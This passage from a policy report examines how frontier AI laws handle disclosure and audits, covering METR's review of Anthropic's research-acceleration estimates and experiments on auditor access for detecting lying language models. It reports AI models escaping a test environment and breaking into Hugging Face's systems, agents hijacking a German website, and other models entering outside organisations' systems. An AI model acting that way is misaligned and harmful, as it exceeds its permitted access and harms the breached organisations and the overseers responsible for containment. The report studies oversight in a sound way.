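The Midas Project reads OpenAI's rule as having one condition, while OpenAI reads it as having two. New York employers can similarly argue that software was only one factor in a decision, but they have to work with DCWP's definition, whereas OpenAI wrote the rule it was interpreting. No court is known to have ruled on the allegation. In an earlier dispute, The Midas Project's founder said that OpenAI had subpoenaed the group's communications, according to The Decoder. OpenAI said that a nearly identical subpoena to another group was part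 of its litigation with Elon Musk.

SB 53 did not require a report of the best-known AI incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. Hugging Face revealed the breach days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) explains that SB 53 limits reports mainly to death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

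Mission Local found that several other incidents also fell outside the law. In some, models from Anthropic and Meta entered other organisations' systems. In another, which Reuters uncovered, agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website in May. The governor's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

The EU's code may have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. It gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. These reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

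No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known, and some state officials have turned to older laws. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under its law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges in the complaint that they made money from ChatGPT despite knowing it was dangerous. The state still has to prove this. In the EU, the main known official step is the AI Office's formal requests for information in August.

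### METR's check of Anthropic's risk report

Some of the most detailed evidence on a frontier developer's disclosures comes from METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI models. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* assessed several dangers, including the possibility that AI would speed up the company's own research. Faster research could leave less time to find and fix safety problems before the next model arrives.

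The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could also compare the public risk report with a private version. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

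Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes from both the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a figure above two seemed "plausible". METR calculated from data in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

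The public statement was literally accurate on that indicator, since 1.97 is below two, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had understated the acceleration. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

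METR's own estimate for October was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. People could honestly disagree within this range, so the private wording is better evidence of an understatement than the October estimate is.

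METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted from the assessment a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where missing evidence mattered.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, gave the same reason in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* when she declined to send the full assessment to a committee of British MPs. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made those conclusions hard to verify.

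METR examined one company, at that company's invitation. The public has no comparable check on other developers, whose descriptions of their research may be more accurate or less. The Comptroller's review of 32 companies in New York had a similar weakness. If only companies that disclose information receive close scrutiny, a developer can avoid criticism by disclosing less.

METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Outside review can therefore lead to a correction even without a fine, at least when the company cooperates.

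### Which lessons carry over

#### Coverage and discretion

New York's 5% posting rate does not show how many employers broke the law, mainly because outsiders cannot tell which employers it covers. A clear list of covered developers avoids this problem. If a developer above California's thresholds has published no framework, it has almost certainly broken the law. Incident reports are harder to interpret because a year without any could mean that nothing serious happened, that a developer missed an incident, or that it decided the incident did not count. Null compliance, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing disclosure breaks the law, can therefore persist for duties that depend on events inside a company.

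Developers also have discretion over what their documents must cover, because SB 53 sets no probability threshold for a "material" risk. One developer might consider a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster material, while another might ignore it.

The duty to follow a published framework may reward vagueness. Suppose one developer promises to cancel a release if its model passes a specific test of hacking ability, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both models pass the test and both developers release them, only the first has clearly broken its promise.

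A developer can also change its framework. Anthropic's August report describes new company thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but the change makes one year's report harder to compare with the next.

#### Models that the public cannot see

A frontier developer's newest model may be hidden from everyone outside the company, much as an employer's hiring software is hidden from applicants. Before the public knows about the model, staff can use it to help build its successor. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment was the day a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees.

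Leaving out internal models can change the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Including the internal models makes that explanation much less plausible.

SB 53 partly addresses developers' internal use of their models through confidential summaries. But the developers write these summaries, so the Office of Emergency Services needs other evidence to find out whether they omit anything. The AI Act mainly covers models that a provider releases in the EU, so it gives regulators less control over a model that never leaves the company.

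#### Data and complaints

Employers in New York often lacked the data for a bias audit because their vendors held it. Frontier developers usually have their own training records, test results and logs, so they have a weaker excuse for an incomplete report. Outside auditors face a difficulty similar to the employers', because they depend on the developer for this information.

Complaints are a poor way to find violations. A member of the public cannot know that a company skipped a safety test on an unreleased model. Employees are more likely to know, but San Francisco Public Press reports that SB 53 protects employees in critical safety roles and leaves out many junior staff, freelancers and outside partners. The law also limits the kinds of danger that covered employees can report with protection.

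#### Lawsuits and fines

Like an employer with a low impact ratio, a developer might fear that a candid report would help someone sue it. Florida's complaint is partly about what OpenAI allegedly knew, and a published warning can be evidence that a developer knew of a risk. SB 53's good-faith exemption protects a developer from the state penalty for a false or misleading statement, but not from other lawsuits.

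No direct evidence shows that this fear influenced Anthropic's wording, and the company said it made the redactions to protect commercial secrets. Developers also disclose unfavourable facts voluntarily. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found that the company did not have to reveal a lot of the new information in the August report, "some of it rather alarming".

For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine under Article 55 would be $300 million, while the maximum for one violation of SB 53 would be $1 million, or about 53 minutes of revenue. The total could be higher for several violations, and the bad publicity might cost the company more than the fine. But if a safety test would delay a major release by a week, the California penalty alone gives the company little financial reason to wait.

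#### Limits of the comparison

Frontier developers differ from the employers, insurers and government agencies covered by the earlier studies. They attract constant press coverage and employ specialists in safety and law, so they may comply more often than an employer that has never heard of Local Law 144. They also have more at stake commercially and can afford to contest an unfavourable interpretation of the law.

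Frontier model developers are too few for reliable compliance statistics. If two out of ten break a rule, deciding one disputed case differently would change the violation rate from 20% to 10% or 30%. The earlier findings are more useful for showing where to look for problems than for predicting how many developers will comply.

### How much access an auditor needs

METR's work shows how much the terms can vary. Goyal and colleagues describe METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and METR (2026) sets out the terms of its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 model. A smaller review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had different terms from both.

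| METR's work in 2026 | What its staff could examine | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, August | Seven agreed questions, over six days at OpenAI's offices, with no chance to query the main model involved | Redact non-public information |
| Mythos 5.1 before release, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of access to the model | Review and edit the summary |
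| Section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, October | The internal version of the report | Veto or redact the review, though it did neither |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews, over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information, including most of the key evidence |

METR did not ask to use the unreleased models in its November assessment. An auditor can learn from records how quickly benchmark scores rose, but may need to examine a model itself to learn whether it deceives people.

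Goyal and colleagues tested how much three resources help with different audits: access to a model's inner workings, the number of queries, and computing power. In each test, they trained a small neural network to act as the auditor and measured how well it did with different amounts of each resource.

In the first test, which was similar to a bias audit, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The model's outputs contain the information needed for this estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had enough computing power, while access to the model's inner workings reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

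The second test simulated a dishonest developer. The auditor asked for the model's answer to one input, and the developer sometimes supplied its answer to a different input. The auditor's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the model's final answers scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries or the computing power. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the auditor could see how strongly the model favoured its answer, by another 0.06 with the internal layer closest to the output, and by 0.05 with the layer closest to the input.

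In the third test, the auditor tried to detect lies by four large language models.

| What the auditor could see | Number of conversations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 100 | 0.92 |
| One internal layer | 3,000 | 0.98 |

If a developer refused access to the internal layers but offered 30 times as many conversations, the auditor would therefore still do slightly worse. The number of extra conversations needed to make up for the missing access varied between models. When the auditor had only the text of the replies, average scores ranged from 0.78 for one model to 0.91 for another, so a legal minimum based on one model might be too low for another.

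Even with all the available data and layers, the auditor scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. A regulator that certified a lie detector using only familiar kinds of lie could greatly overestimate its usefulness.

These tests do not establish what access a frontier audit requires. The first two used very small models, and the third used openly available models with up to 72 billion parameters and a fixed set of example lies. The researchers did not vary access to documents, logs or staff, which METR relied on most. The results do support setting access requirements separately for each audit question, because an auditor can check for differences between groups mainly from outputs but needs to see more of the model to catch a developer that supplies false answers.

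### Proposals and objections

#### Filing full reports with a regulator

A developer could publish a redacted risk report and file the complete version with a regulator. Officials could then compare the versions, as METR did, and ask why a private estimate near two was published as "not yet" two. The same arrangement could cover outside assessments. Developers already send California confidential summaries about internal models, but a summary can hide such differences in wording.

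Developers object that leaks could help competitors or hackers. In Britain, after Anthropic declined to hand over the complete METR assessment, the chair of the House of Commons business committee, Liam Byrne (2026), asked for it again on a confidential basis by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still disclose it to his committee. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

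Confidential filing meets much of the secrecy objection, although every additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. Confidentiality also leaves the public dependent on the regulator's judgement. The regulator could reduce that problem without revealing research methods by publishing a short statement of what it checked and whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions.

#### Powers to inspect

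Regulators also need a way to find out what developers have left out. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. SB 53 gives California's agencies no comparable power to test models and does not require outside audits. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, included audits in an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. He predicts that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits.

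Inspections need scarce specialists, but the number of hours is manageable. METR's November assessment took about 27.5 weeks of one person's work. Two such assessments a year at each of ten developers would need about 11 full-time people. At a hypothetical $500,000 per person in salary and overheads, this would cost around $5.3 million a year. Testing models directly would add computing costs, and developers would have to spend staff time answering questions.

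Regulators may find it harder to recruit experts than to get funding, as Europe's data protection authorities have, because AI developers compete for the same people. A regulator could begin with a few unannounced checks on specific claims, such as a company's statement that it ran a test before staff began using a model. These checks would require less expertise than a full assessment.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

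Some developers and researchers favour placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see models before release. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included such evaluators in the legislation he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with more independence. An evaluator who works beside a company's staff every day can learn about problems that never appear in a report. But a company that chooses and pays its evaluator can also replace one who causes trouble. Bias auditors in New York have the same conflict of interest.

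A regulator could assign evaluators and pay them from a fund that all covered developers pay into, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment. Repeating some of their tests would also discourage careless work. Before the evaluation begins, the contract should specify what evaluators can publish. METR was able to disclose that Anthropic had redacted important evidence, so readers at least knew where to be cautious. If a contract forbids even this, an evaluator might appear to approve of a report that it found misleading.

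#### Protecting people and companies that report problems

California could extend whistleblower protection to contractors, junior staff and other workers who see how a company tests its models. It could also protect someone who reports a skipped test even if no one has been hurt. Companies may object that more people would pass on trade secrets or make mistaken accusations. Limiting the protection to reports made to the authorities would reduce the risk to trade secrets, and officials could investigate an accusation before naming the company.

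Legislators could also widen the definition of an incident. If a model breaks into another organisation's systems during a test, it has shown a dangerous ability and its containment has failed, even if nobody is injured. Requiring a report of every unexpected action would overwhelm officials with trivial cases, so the law could focus on events such as unauthorised access to outside systems.

Developers might report incidents more openly if courts could not use the reports against them, but that protection could harm people with a genuine claim. A narrower rule would protect only the report and leave the underlying logs and test results available to a court. Victims could still prove what happened, and a company would gain nothing by delaying its report.

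#### Regulatory capture

Some critics suspect that large developers support regulation because it would burden their competitors. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The concern has some basis, because a fixed cost is easier for a large company to bear. A $500,000 audit takes 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, and 0.005% for one that earns $10 billion.

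California's revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from most duties, and a charge based on revenue could spread the cost of inspections more evenly. Neither measure would stop large developers from influencing the technical rules. They know the most about frontier models and employ many of the experts a regulator would consult. A regulator could limit that influence by publishing companies' comments on draft rules, restricting moves between its staff and the developers it inspects, and seeking advice from researchers who do not depend on those developers for money or access.
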